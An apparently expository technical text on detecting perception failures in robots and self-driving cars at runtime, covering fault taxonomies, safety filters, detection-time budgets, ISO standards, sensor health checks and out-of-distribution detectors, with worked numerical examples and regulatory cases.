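# Detecting perception failure at runtime and falling back to conservative behavior

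## What perception failure is and how a robot can respond to it

A robot acts on a description of its surroundings that its software produces from sensor data, and that description can show a clear lane when a person is standing in it. A perception failure is an output of the perception system that is wrong or missing in a way that matters for the robot's task. For example, placing a parked car ten centimetres too far to the left does no harm on a wide road, but an error of the same size would ruin a robot arm's grasp. To catch such failures, engineers add a monitor, a component that assesses whether the perception system is reliable while the robot is running. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, handing over to a simpler controller, stopping, landing, holding still or asking a person.

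Engineers worked on this problem long before robots had neural networks. In aviation and process control (the automatic running of plants such as refineries), they installed duplicate sensors or wrote a mathematical model of the machine. They compared each measurement with the other sensor's reading or the model's prediction, and treated a large difference, or residual, as a sign of a fault. This method is hard to apply to camera images, because no equation predicts where the next pedestrian will appear. Robot-vision researchers of the 2010s therefore tried to learn the failures from examples. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace the idea to Jammalamadaka and colleagues, who trained a classifier to recognise when a program for estimating human poses had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues generalised it in a system named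 "alert", which predicted from an image whether a vision system would fail on it. Daftry and colleagues used alert on a small drone to predict when it would fail to navigate safely. Grimmett and colleagues argued that the usual performance scores were inadequate for classifiers used in mission-critical decisions, and that a good classifier should also express uncertainty when uncertainty is warranted.

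### From sensor to motor

A self-driving car on a city street measures its surroundings many times a second with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and measures its own motion with an inertial unit. A perception model, today usually a neural network, turns the images into labelled objects, such as a box around a pedestrian. An estimator merges these detections with the motion measurements into the state estimate, which describes where the car is, how it is moving and what surrounds it. The planner uses the state estimate to choose a path and a speed. A safety filter, if the car has one, checks whether each command is safe given the state estimate and changes it if not. The motors and brakes carry out the resulting command, and the cycle repeats with new measurements as the car moves. Some robots combine these stages. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues,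 2026), a survey of robots that learn, also covers models that turn images and instructions directly into actions, which may leave no list of objects to inspect.

Every stage can fail, and many failures leave a measurable trace. *Physical AI* pairs typical failures with the signals that reveal them. Too much light saturates an image and hides obstacles, and software can count the saturated pixels. Drift in an inertial unit shows up as a bias, and an estimator's residuals grow when it diverges. Lost packets and mismatched timestamps indicate a bad connection. These signals are easy to compute because software doesn't need to know what is in the scene. For the same reason, they can all stay normal when a detector misses a pedestrian in a sharp, well-exposed frame.

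### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

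Whether a problem counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose developers trained a pedestrian detector on photographs with almost no wheelchairs in them. That gap is a fault, which lies dormant until someone in a wheelchair crosses the road and the detector outputs nothing. The detector has then failed, but the car so far has only an error in its state estimate, and it fails only if it drives into the person. Many such errors never lead to a collision, since the person may turn back or the lidar may detect the obstacle that the camera missed. Runtime monitoring has to work in the interval between the perception system's failure and the robot's.

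When a camera dies, frames stop arriving, and any program that checks timestamps can raise an alarm almost at once. A missed pedestrian is harder to notice because the detector still delivers a well-formed list of objects on time, and that list may look exactly like the list for an empty crossing. A perception failure that raises no alarm is called a silent failure. (In older work, Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all.) Whether a failure is silent also depends on which checks the designers installed. If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last frame under fresh timestamps, the failure goes unnoticed until some program compares one frame with the next.

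A monitor can also fail silently. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and as part of the change it added a degradation detection system to its driving software, FSD. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the problem under investigation as that system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents that may be linked to the problem, including one fatal crash. In several of the crashes, according to the regulator, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". If that account is correct, the perception system missed a car and the monitor failed to detect the conditions that made this likely. The cause has not yet been established.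 NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, refers to a "potential failure" to alert the driver in time.

### Why a safety filter does not catch a missing obstacle

One might expect the safety filter to deal with all this, since it checks every command whether or not there is an alarm. A simple braking rule shows why it cannot. A car moving at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path. The filter computes the margin

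h = d − v²/2a

and lets commands through while h is positive. When h reaches zero, it orders full braking. For a stationary obstacle the rule is sound. Under full braking d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance also shrinks at the rate v, so h stays constant and the car comes to rest before it passes the obstacle's position. (A real rule adds a buffer and the time the brakes need to respond.) Control barrier functions, a widely used family of safety filters, generalise this: the designer describes the safe states by a condition h ≥ 0, and the filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping h from becoming negative.

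Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s², so its stopping distance is 18.75 m. A pedestrian stands in the lane 30 m ahead, and a broken-down van blocks the lane at 80 m. If both are in the state estimate, h is 11.25 m, and the car drives on for 0.75 seconds, then brakes and stops in time. If the pedestrian is missing from the estimate, the nearest obstacle is the van, h is 61.25 m, and the filter keeps passing the command to hold speed. Two seconds later the car hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s. At that moment the filter, which is working correctly, still computes a margin of 31.25 m because its d is the distance to the van instead of the pedestrian.

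Control theorists usually state this dependence as an assumption. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), controller designers commonly assume that the estimate at least converges to the true state over time, and *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) find that traditional safety monitors make the same kind of assumption. They describe a version of the braking rule that works well for an industrial robot with a laser scanner, because the laser measures distance directly. A simple laser signal is not enough when the right response depends on what the object is. For example, a car that stops for pedestrians but only slows for moving vehicles has to tell the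 two apart.

Filters can tolerate small errors. If the measured distance may be off by up to 2 m, the designer subtracts 2 m from it, and the car starts braking at 20.75 m. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) cites such filters, which guarantee safety as long as the perception error stays within a known bound. But the missed pedestrian causes a 50 m error in d. A filter that allowed for 50 m would brake for anything within 69 m, which would make city driving impossible.

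Another approach treats detection as probabilistic. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) assigns a probability to detecting an unsafe region from each new measurement, based on where the region lies relative to the robot, and derives bounds on safe travel that hold with high probability. This accounts better for missed objects, but the bounds depend on the assumed detection probability being accurate, and fog can change the actual probability within minutes. The robot therefore still needs a monitor to check whether perception is currently as good as the filter requires. This monitor should fail independently of the filter. Gao and colleagues warn that one failure in state estimation can disable both the driving policy and its safeguard.

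### What a monitor can check

Engineers build monitors to check three things, each narrower than the one before. The first is whether the robot is within its operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, light and speed in which it is designed to work. The second is whether the input resembles the perception model's training data. The third is whether the model is wrong on that particular input.

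*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts monitors by these questions and by the data each one inspects. An operational-domain monitor compares measured quantities such as position with written limits, often using extra sensors. Engineers can verify and certify it because its rules are explicit. An out-of-distribution monitor examines the input, for example by comparing an image's brightness with the range found in the training images. Both can reject an input before the perception model has run. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal activations or its output for signs of a mistake.

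The notion of model scope comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Write f(x) for the model's answer on input x and Ω(x) for the correct answer. The scope of the model is then

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

and every input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, however familiar it looks. If the developers retrain the network, its scope changes, even though the road and the training data stay the same.

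Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the operational domain, with the model's scope overlapping it. Good data collection follows this nesting, but real data sets can depart from it. In the runway images they used for their experiment, only about 64 percent of the training set lay inside the domain they had specified.

Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs often do not coincide. Guérin and colleagues took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and made the test images progressively brighter. Accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4 percent at the first step and 37.9 percent at the last. Even at the last step, the network labelled one photograph of a cat correctly, yet it mislabelled an ordinary photograph of a frog. An out-of-distribution monitor would reject the correct cat label and accept the wrong frog label.

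Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by telling it whether each image was familiar. They ran it on 27 combinations of image sets with two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed objects from classes the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. It did worse with blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images, and it also rejected many correct answers. These benchmarks use small images, so the exact figure means little for a robot. If anything, it is too low. Each test added a whole set of unfamiliar images to a familiar one, while a robot on its usual route meets mostly familiar scenes. Its errors on those scenes, which such a detector misses, would make up a larger share of the total.

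So the third question is the one that matters for safety. No monitor can answer it directly, because that would require knowing the correct output, and a robot that knew the correct output would not need the perception model. Monitors have to use indirect evidence, including answers to the two broader questions. Those answers are most useful when the model cannot be right. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with no category for dogs. Any label the model assigns to the dog's pixels will be wrong.

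### Detecting, deciding and acting

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if the robot responds to it. After the monitor detects a problem, a component that can command the motors chooses a response, and the robot carries it out and then checks whether it can resume its task. Rahman and colleagues list the usual responses as handing control to a less capable but safe system, handing it to a human operator, or entering a fail-safe mode. For an automated road vehicle, the last resort is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Stopping can be unsafe for other robots. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot may fall over if it freezes in mid-stride. The response should also not depend on the component that has failed. A car with a blinded camera can brake in its lane, but it may no longer have the perception it needs to pull over to the shoulder.

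A monitor has little time to raise an alarm. In the braking example, the car has to start braking within 0.75 seconds of the moment when the pedestrian is 30 m away. If the alarm comes after one second and full braking follows at once, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). That is much better than 54 km/h, but the alarm was correct and still came too late to prevent the collision. Engineers therefore measure both whether the alarm comes and the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a perception failure to the alarm.

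The loop can miss a perception failure, which is then silent, or raise a false alarm when perception is good enough for the task. Most monitors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces silent failures but increases false alarms. False alarms are hard to count, because when a car brakes and no collision follows, the alarm may have been needless or may have prevented a death. Gao and colleagues stress that a successful intervention does not make the alarm before it false, and that the count needs independent evidence of what was going wrong. How many false alarms a robot can tolerate depends largely on its fallback. A delivery robot that only slows down for a few seconds can tolerate more of them than a drone that may be lost in an emergency landing.

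## Deciding which failures must be caught and how quickly

Perception systems make small errors all the time, and a car that stopped for each one would hardly move. Before building a monitor, designers list the possible failures and pick out those that endanger the task. They then work out how long the robot can safely keep operating before the monitor detects each one.

Designers can list the failures to catch by starting from the possible harms or from the sensors. To start from the harms, they do a hazard analysis. In one that Ferreira and colleagues describe, Machin and colleagues first wrote safety objectives in ordinary language, such as that a robot must not collide with a human, and then turned each objective into a condition on quantities that the robot can measure. To start from the sensors, designers ask what can go wrong with each device and what the data would then look like.

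### Sensor faults and their symptoms

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults into five classes by cause. The table gives one example of each class and the kind of check they suggest for it.

| Class | Example | Symptom | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A lidar's laser diode ages | Weaker pulses, so distant objects disappear | Health indicators for each sensor |
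| Environmental | Radar waves bounce off roadside structures | A ghost target where there is no object | Health indicators and multi-sensor diagnosis |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a camera relative to the lidar | The two sensors place the same object in different spots | Consistency between sensors |
| Software | A timing error delays camera frames | Objects appear where they were a moment ago | Timestamps and frame order |
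| Combined ("synergistic") | An unbalanced lidar scanner operates in fog | Blind spots that shift from scan to scan | None given; checks for single faults may miss it |

Some of these faults, such as camera delay, are easy to underestimate because the image may still be sharp. Possenti and colleagues simulate camera delays of up to 0.8 seconds. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) covers 20 m in that time, so a stationary obstacle that appears to be 50 m away is really 30 m away.

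How long a fault lasts also matters to the designer. A ghost target may vanish as the car moves on, while a misaligned camera stays misaligned until someone recalibrates it. Slow drift is especially dangerous because the car keeps working while its sensors' readings drift apart. The combined class has less evidence behind it than the other four because Possenti and colleagues derived it by pairing faults from those classes, so it describes what could happen, not what fleets have reported. They also released 94 software routines that add faults to recorded sensor data for testing.

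Their list stops at the sensor's own software, so the perception network's mistakes need a separate list. Ferreira and colleagues describe several inputs that can mislead a network while every sensor works. A detector trained on summer images may fail on pedestrians in winter clothes, and a truck lying on its side may confuse a model that has only learned upright ones. An attacker can paint black lines on the road that the network mistakes for lane markings. A spare camera would not help detect the pedestrians in winter clothes, since it would deliver the same picture. Networks also make mistakes on familiar scenes.

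### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

The car industry handles these two lists under different standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. A dead pixel, a loose connector and a crashed driver program all fall under this standard. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as designed but are still not good enough for the scene (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022).

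ISO calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as a missing rule for how the car should treat an uncommon road sign, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's limited range. The insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition in the scene activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy.

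Most failures of learned perception fit this second pattern. The detector that overlooked the person in the wheelchair for lack of training images would still miss them with a new camera, cables and computer, because the network is computing what its developers trained it to compute. ISO accordingly assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. But a memory error that corrupts the network's weights is a hardware fault, and a programming mistake that swaps the red and blue channels of every image is a software fault, so both belong under ISO 26262.

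The boundary between faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a matter of convention. In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a gap in the training data is itself a fault. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different countermeasures. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262, environmental faults under ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*), and combined faults under both. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers output insufficiencies of AI components together with systematic errors and random hardware errors. A new edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

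A self-test can find a broken component, but it can't detect a perception failure that happens while every component works. To catch those failures, the monitor's designer has to think about scenes instead of components, and nobody can list every scene in advance. ISO 21448 therefore has separate steps for evaluating known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

The list should also include the monitor's own insufficiencies. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the car steer wrongly, and another makes the camera overlook an inattentive driver. Harm occurs only if both conditions arise while the driver is inattentive. This is much more likely if a single condition, such as low sun, can cause both failures.

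### The same error, different hazards

The usual scores for object detectors count a missed parked vehicle behind the car the same as a missed cyclist ahead in its lane, although only missing the cyclist can lead the car to hit someone. Speed and distance also matter. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues on an automated car, in which a learned obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances to other vehicles.

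In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Antonante, Veer and colleagues built a method that ranks perception errors by their effect on the car's plan, because detectable failures occur too often for the car to perform a safety manoeuvre after each one.

The method starts once another monitor has found a failure. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle, the camera does not, and the perception system discards the radar detection. The method constructs an alternative scene that contains the obstacle. A prediction model generates 1,000 possible futures for the perceived scene and 1,000 for the alternative, all with the car following its current plan. The method then scores the risk of each future, for example from the distance and relative velocity between the car and other road users.

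Let A be the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative. The method chooses a limit θ that a large share p of the perceived futures stay within, and estimates

R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

which is the probability that the alternative scene is risky when the perceived one looks acceptable. Antonante and colleagues sample the two scenes separately, so they do not know how A and B depend on each other. They therefore compute the smallest value that R could take under any dependence. If q is the share of alternative futures with B ≤ θ, and q is smaller than p, that value is 1 − q/p, before a correction for the limited number of samples. The alarm goes off when it exceeds 0.9. With p = 0.99, this means that fewer than about 10 percent of the alternative futures stay within a limit that 99 percent of the perceived futures meet. A cyclist in the lane can easily push the numbers that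 far. A parked car behind hardly changes them, and the alarm stays silent.

Antonante and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 100 scenarios they designed by hand. Each scenario had at least one perception failure, but only 24 ended in a collision. They compared the method with a simple collision probability and with a reachability analysis, which assumes that the car and the other road users may all steer towards a collision. The table shows the counts implied by the published results. F1 combines the share of collisions caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

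| Method | Collisions caught (of 24) | Alarms without a collision (of 76) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonante and colleagues, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Antonante and colleagues, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 0.70 |
| Collision probability, best setting | 22 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Reachability analysis | 23 | 71 | 0.39 |

All of the methods caught nearly every collision, so the gain comes almost entirely from avoiding needless alarms. Some of the 5 remaining alarms may have been justified, because several came from failures involving a road user close to the car, and the scoring counted a near miss as harmless.

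The test is weak evidence of how often the method would work on a road, because Antonante and colleagues supplied the failure to it. They produced the alternative scene by adding small random errors to the true one, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m for positions. A real monitor would have to construct that scene from its own sensors, and if every sensor missed the cyclist, the alternative scene would omit the cyclist too. The method can sort failures that another monitor has found, but it does nothing about failures that go undetected.

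### How much time the monitor has

A dangerous failure also needs a deadline. Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle that is missing from its state estimate, and let D be the distance to the obstacle when the failure starts. The car continues at speed v during the detection delay t_det and during the time t_act that the brakes need to respond. After that it needs v²/2a to stop at deceleration a. To stop in time,

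v(t_det + t_act) + v²/2a ≤ D

and so the longest allowed detection delay is

t_det = (D − v²/2a)/v − t_act

If v = 25 m/s, a = 6 m/s², D = 100 m and t_act = 0.3 s, the braking distance is 52.1 m, which leaves 47.9 m. The car covers that in 1.9 seconds. The brakes take up 0.3 seconds of this, so the monitor has about 1.6 seconds. A sensor running at 10 frames per second delivers 16 frames in that time.

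The budget shrinks by 0.4 seconds for every 10 m of distance lost, falling from 0.8 seconds at 80 m to 0.02 seconds at 60 m, which is less than the interval between two frames. Bad weather shortens it further. If rain reduces the possible deceleration to 4 m/s², the budget at 100 m falls from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, and the rain may also reduce the sensing range. Slowing from 25 to 20 m/s raises the budget at 60 m from 0.02 to about 1 second, which is why designers derive speed limits from sensing range.

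All the monitor's computing has to fit into these 1.6 seconds. The risk estimate of Antonante and colleagues took an average of 0.29 seconds on a powerful desktop computer, nearly a fifth of that time, and finding the failure takes additional time. Their alarms came a median of 3.0 seconds before the collision. To stop from 25 m/s, the car in the example needs the alarm about 2.4 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, so a typical alarm would have been early enough, with only about 0.6 seconds to spare.

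The formula assumes a stationary obstacle. If a cyclist is riding away from the car at 5 m/s, the car only has to slow to the cyclist's speed, so the designer can replace v with the closing speed of 20 m/s. The budget at 100 m is then about 3 seconds. For an oncoming vehicle, the formula overestimates the budget.

ISO 26262 contains a related quantity, the fault tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. If the hazardous event in the example is the impact, the interval is 100 m divided by 25 m/s, or 4 seconds, of which 1.6 seconds are allotted to the monitor. The designer has to divide the interval in this way, and according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires the division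 but offers very little guidance on it. The endpoint is also uncertain, since engineers commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

Deciding when to start the clock can be just as hard. If a connector breaks, the clock starts at that moment, but a network can overlook a cyclist without any part breaking, so the designer has to start the clock when the cyclist should have entered the state estimate. With a slow fault such as an ageing laser, the monitor can raise the alarm before any obstacle appears. At 25 m/s the example car needs to detect obstacles at least 60 m ahead even if it reacts instantly, so the designer can require an alarm well before the lidar's range falls that low.

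### Writing the requirement

"The monitor shall detect perception failures" is useless as a requirement, because no test could show whether a monitor meets it. A usable requirement names the condition, the signal, the deadline and the response. For the example car, it could read as follows:

> On a dry motorway, at speeds up to 25 m/s, a stationary obstacle in the planned path is missing from the state estimate (condition). Lidar points from the obstacle match no object in the estimate (signal). If the obstacle first comes into view at 100 m, the monitor raises the alarm within 1.6 seconds (deadline). The car then brakes in its lane at 6 m/s² (response).

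The condition has to include speed and road surface because the deadline depends on both. It also limits which cases the requirement covers. An obstacle that first comes into view at 70 m, for example, needs either a separate requirement with a deadline of 0.4 seconds or a lower speed. The signal has to be something the robot can measure. The software can't compute "a missing obstacle" directly, but it can compute a mismatch, such as lidar points without a corresponding object. If the lidar also misses the obstacle, the designer needs another signal.

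The response depends on the robot. An immediate stop can be dangerous for legged robots, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that combine learned perception with physical action, reports the same danger for robots that are carrying a load or are in physical contact with something. Even for a car, the designer has to choose the response before fixing the deadline, because gentler braking requires an earlier alarm. A car braking at 3 m/s² for its passengers' comfort needs 104 m to stop from 25 m/s, so an alarm raised 100 m from an obstacle would come too late, even with no detection delay.

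## Checking sensor input for blockage, bad weather and unfamiliar scenes

The simplest monitors check that sensor data arrive on time and that the image is clear enough to use. These checks need no information about what is in the scene. Learned monitors compare each image with the perception model's training data.

### Checking that the sensor works

A heartbeat check measures the time since the last frame arrived. A camera running at 10 frames per second should deliver one every 0.1 seconds, and the monitor might raise an alarm after 0.3 seconds without one. A car at 25 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time. Because a busy computer sometimes delivers a frame late, engineers record normal operation and set the limit just above the longest gap. A timestamp check subtracts the capture time from the current time, which reveals frames that arrive regularly but late. It works only if the camera's clock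 and the computer's clock agree. Comparing successive frames reveals a frozen camera, because random noise in each exposure means two real frames are almost never identical, even when the car is parked.

Exposure checks count the pixels at the top or bottom of the brightness scale. A count over the whole image can be misleading because low sun may saturate only a small patch, such as 2 percent of the frame, that contains the car ahead. Designers therefore divide the image into tiles and set a stricter limit for the tiles that cover the planned path.

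For blur, a common measure is the variance of the Laplacian. At each pixel the software computes

L = I_left + I_right + I_up + I_down − 4·I_centre

where I is brightness. Sharp edges produce large positive and negative values of L, so L varies a lot across a sharp image and little across a blurred one. Engineers record the variance on drives with a clean lens and set the limit at a low percentile, such as the lowest 1 percent. A blank wall or a snowfield also scores low. If two cameras have overlapping views and only one of them scores low there, the lens is the likelier cause.

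A patch of mud on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the rest of the scene moves. A blockage check divides the image into tiles, measures how much each one changes over a few seconds of driving, and flags those that hardly change. The car's own bonnet and clear sky also change little, so the designer has to exclude the bonnet and allow for the sky. The check needs motion, so it cannot confirm that a camera is unblocked before the car sets off.

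### Rules on place, weather and light

A robot's camera can work properly in a place or weather that the robot was not designed for. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. Checking the car's position against a map would prevent this problem, but it would not help with a rare European sign that the detector never learned properly.

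Dario and colleagues trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Their rule-based monitor accepted an image only if the aircraft was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of the centreline, and within set limits on descent angle, roll, pitch and yaw. Their written definition of the domain also required clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but the monitor could not check either condition because the data included no record of weather or lighting.

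The network was wrong on 20 percent of the test images under a strict standard, which required the predicted box to overlap the true one by at least 70 percent (shared area divided by combined area). The monitor rejected 20.5 percent of the images as outside its limits, and the network was wrong on 22 percent of those, barely more than its overall error rate. A rule of this kind is therefore a poor detector of errors, but it is still useful for keeping an aircraft out of conditions that nobody has tested.

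Rules on weather also require a way to measure it. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi encountered heavy smoke on June 20 that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The robotaxi drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar event in its records.

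Zoox describes its fix, released on July 15, as an enhancement of an "existing capability" for detecting smoke, so the vehicles already had some check for smoke, but an inadequate one. Zoox left the cause blank in the report, so it is unclear whether the software failed to recognise the smoke or recognised it too late. Before the new software was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. These measures restrict where the vehicles go, so they work even if a vehicle cannot recognise smoke, provided that the company hears about the fire in time. The problem extends beyond Zoox. Shepardson (2026), in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, reports that NHTSA sent a letter to developers of self-driving cars about robotaxis that failed to respond to smoke, fire, flares, flashing lights and traffic cones.

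### Comparing an image with the training images

Engineers cannot write a rule for every kind of haze. Out-of-distribution detectors take their limits from the training data instead.

The simplest version uses a few statistics of the whole image. Dario and colleagues computed brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. For each statistic they fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a limited range, to the values from the training images. If F is the fitted cumulative distribution of a statistic s, the monitor accepts an image x only when

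F⁻¹(α) ≤ s(x) ≤ F⁻¹(1 − α)

holds for all four statistics. The calibration step is the choice of α. If α is 1 percent, each statistic excludes about 2 percent of the training images, so all four together exclude at most about 8 percent.

The monitor rejected 19 percent of the test images. The increase probably comes partly from the new runways and partly from test images outside the operational domain. Limits that reject few training images can reject many more images from a new place. Dario and colleagues also altered the test images at three levels of severity. The table gives the results for the medium level, recalculated as shares of the network's wrong and correct answers.

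| Test images | Network wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the monitor rejected roughly equal shares of wrong and correct answers. It can detect fog but cannot identify which foggy images the network will get wrong, so it is useful for choosing a lower speed for the next few minutes but not for deciding whether to trust a particular detection. In medium fog, the network was still right on 74 percent of the images, and an aircraft that followed the monitor would have discarded most of those correct answers.

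The frosted-glass row is more worrying because this blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about as many images as it did without any blur. Defocus smooths edges, which changes the edge statistic. Frosted glass shifts pixels around locally, which may leave the four statistics nearly unchanged while ruining the outline of the runway. A monitor based on statistics can only detect changes that affect the statistics its designer picked.

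### Why an unusual object can go unnoticed

All of the alterations in the table affect the whole image. Researchers call this a covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, a street at night is darker than the images a model saw if it was trained in daytime, but the label for a car is still "car". In a semantic shift, the content itself is new, like the dog shown to the model trained on Cityscapes.

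Whole-image statistics are nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar content, because a dangerous object can be small. Suppose a mattress on the road covers 1 percent of the frame. Even if it is 100 grey levels brighter than the asphalt, on a scale from 0 to 255, it raises the average brightness by only one level. The shadow of a passing truck changes the average more. If the limits were narrow enough for the mattress to trigger an alarm, nearly every frame would trigger one.

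Autoencoders are one attempt to solve this. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Developers train the pair on normal images, in the hope that it will reconstruct anything else badly. The suspicion score is the average squared difference between the n pixel values of the original x and those of the reconstruction x̂:

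e(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

To calibrate it, the developers compute e on normal images kept out of training and set the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99th. An autoencoder reconstructs its own training images unusually well, so a threshold based on those would cause too many false alarms. The separate images should also come from different places than the training images. Dario and colleagues divided their training data by runway because two pictures of the same runway are too alike to count as independent.

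The reconstruction error responds to odd textures, noise and damaged image regions, but averaging still hides small objects. If the autoencoder's error on the mattress is four times its usual error, the score for the whole frame rises by only 3 percent. Developers can score small patches and take the worst one, but then leaves and fences also set off alarms because they are hard to reconstruct. Unfamiliar objects can also score low if they are plain. An autoencoder may reproduce the side of a white trailer well without ever having seen one. Fog can lower the score because it removes fine detail, so a designer who wants to catch fog this way has to treat an unusually low error as suspicious too.

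### Measuring distance between features

A perception network converts an image into lists of numbers, called features, before producing its output. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, even when their pixels differ. A feature-distance detector stores the features of the training data and measures how far a new input's features are from them.

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For every class c, the developers compute the average feature vector μ_c, and they compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together around those averages. The score of an input with features z is its squared distance to the closest class:

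M(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 5 units from the average in the first feature scores 0.25, and one 5 units from the average in the second scores 25. An ordinary distance would treat the two inputs alike. Estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes many examples, because with fewer examples than features the estimated matrix has no inverse and the developers have to adjust it.

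The formula also assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. Suppose the training images of cars come half from daylight and half from night, and that one feature is near −5 by day and near +5 at night. The average is 0. A car at dusk with a value of 0 then gets the lowest possible score, although no training image resembled it. A nearest-neighbor detector avoids this mistake. It stores the training features themselves and uses the distance to the k-th closest one,

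r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

usually after scaling all vectors to the same length. The car at dusk is about 5 units from its nearest neighbors, far more than a typical daytime car. The cost is memory and search time: 100,000 stored vectors of 512 numbers take up about 200 megabytes, and the robot has to search them for every input. The threshold for either distance comes from separate normal data, as with the autoencoder, and the developers choose k on the same data.

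Feature distances can detect new content that pixel statistics miss, but only if the network's features represent it. A network trained to separate cars from pedestrians is not trained to keep the features that distinguish a horse from both, so the horse may end up close to the cars. An alarm is also harder to interpret, because it may come from a strange input or from the network's error on a normal one. For this reason, Dario and colleagues class these detectors as out-of-model-scope monitors, along with softmax and energy scores, which use the network's output.

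Most of these methods come from research on classifying whole images, and very few suit a detector that has to find several objects in one frame. A monitor that checks the features of each detected object cannot check an object that the network fails to detect.

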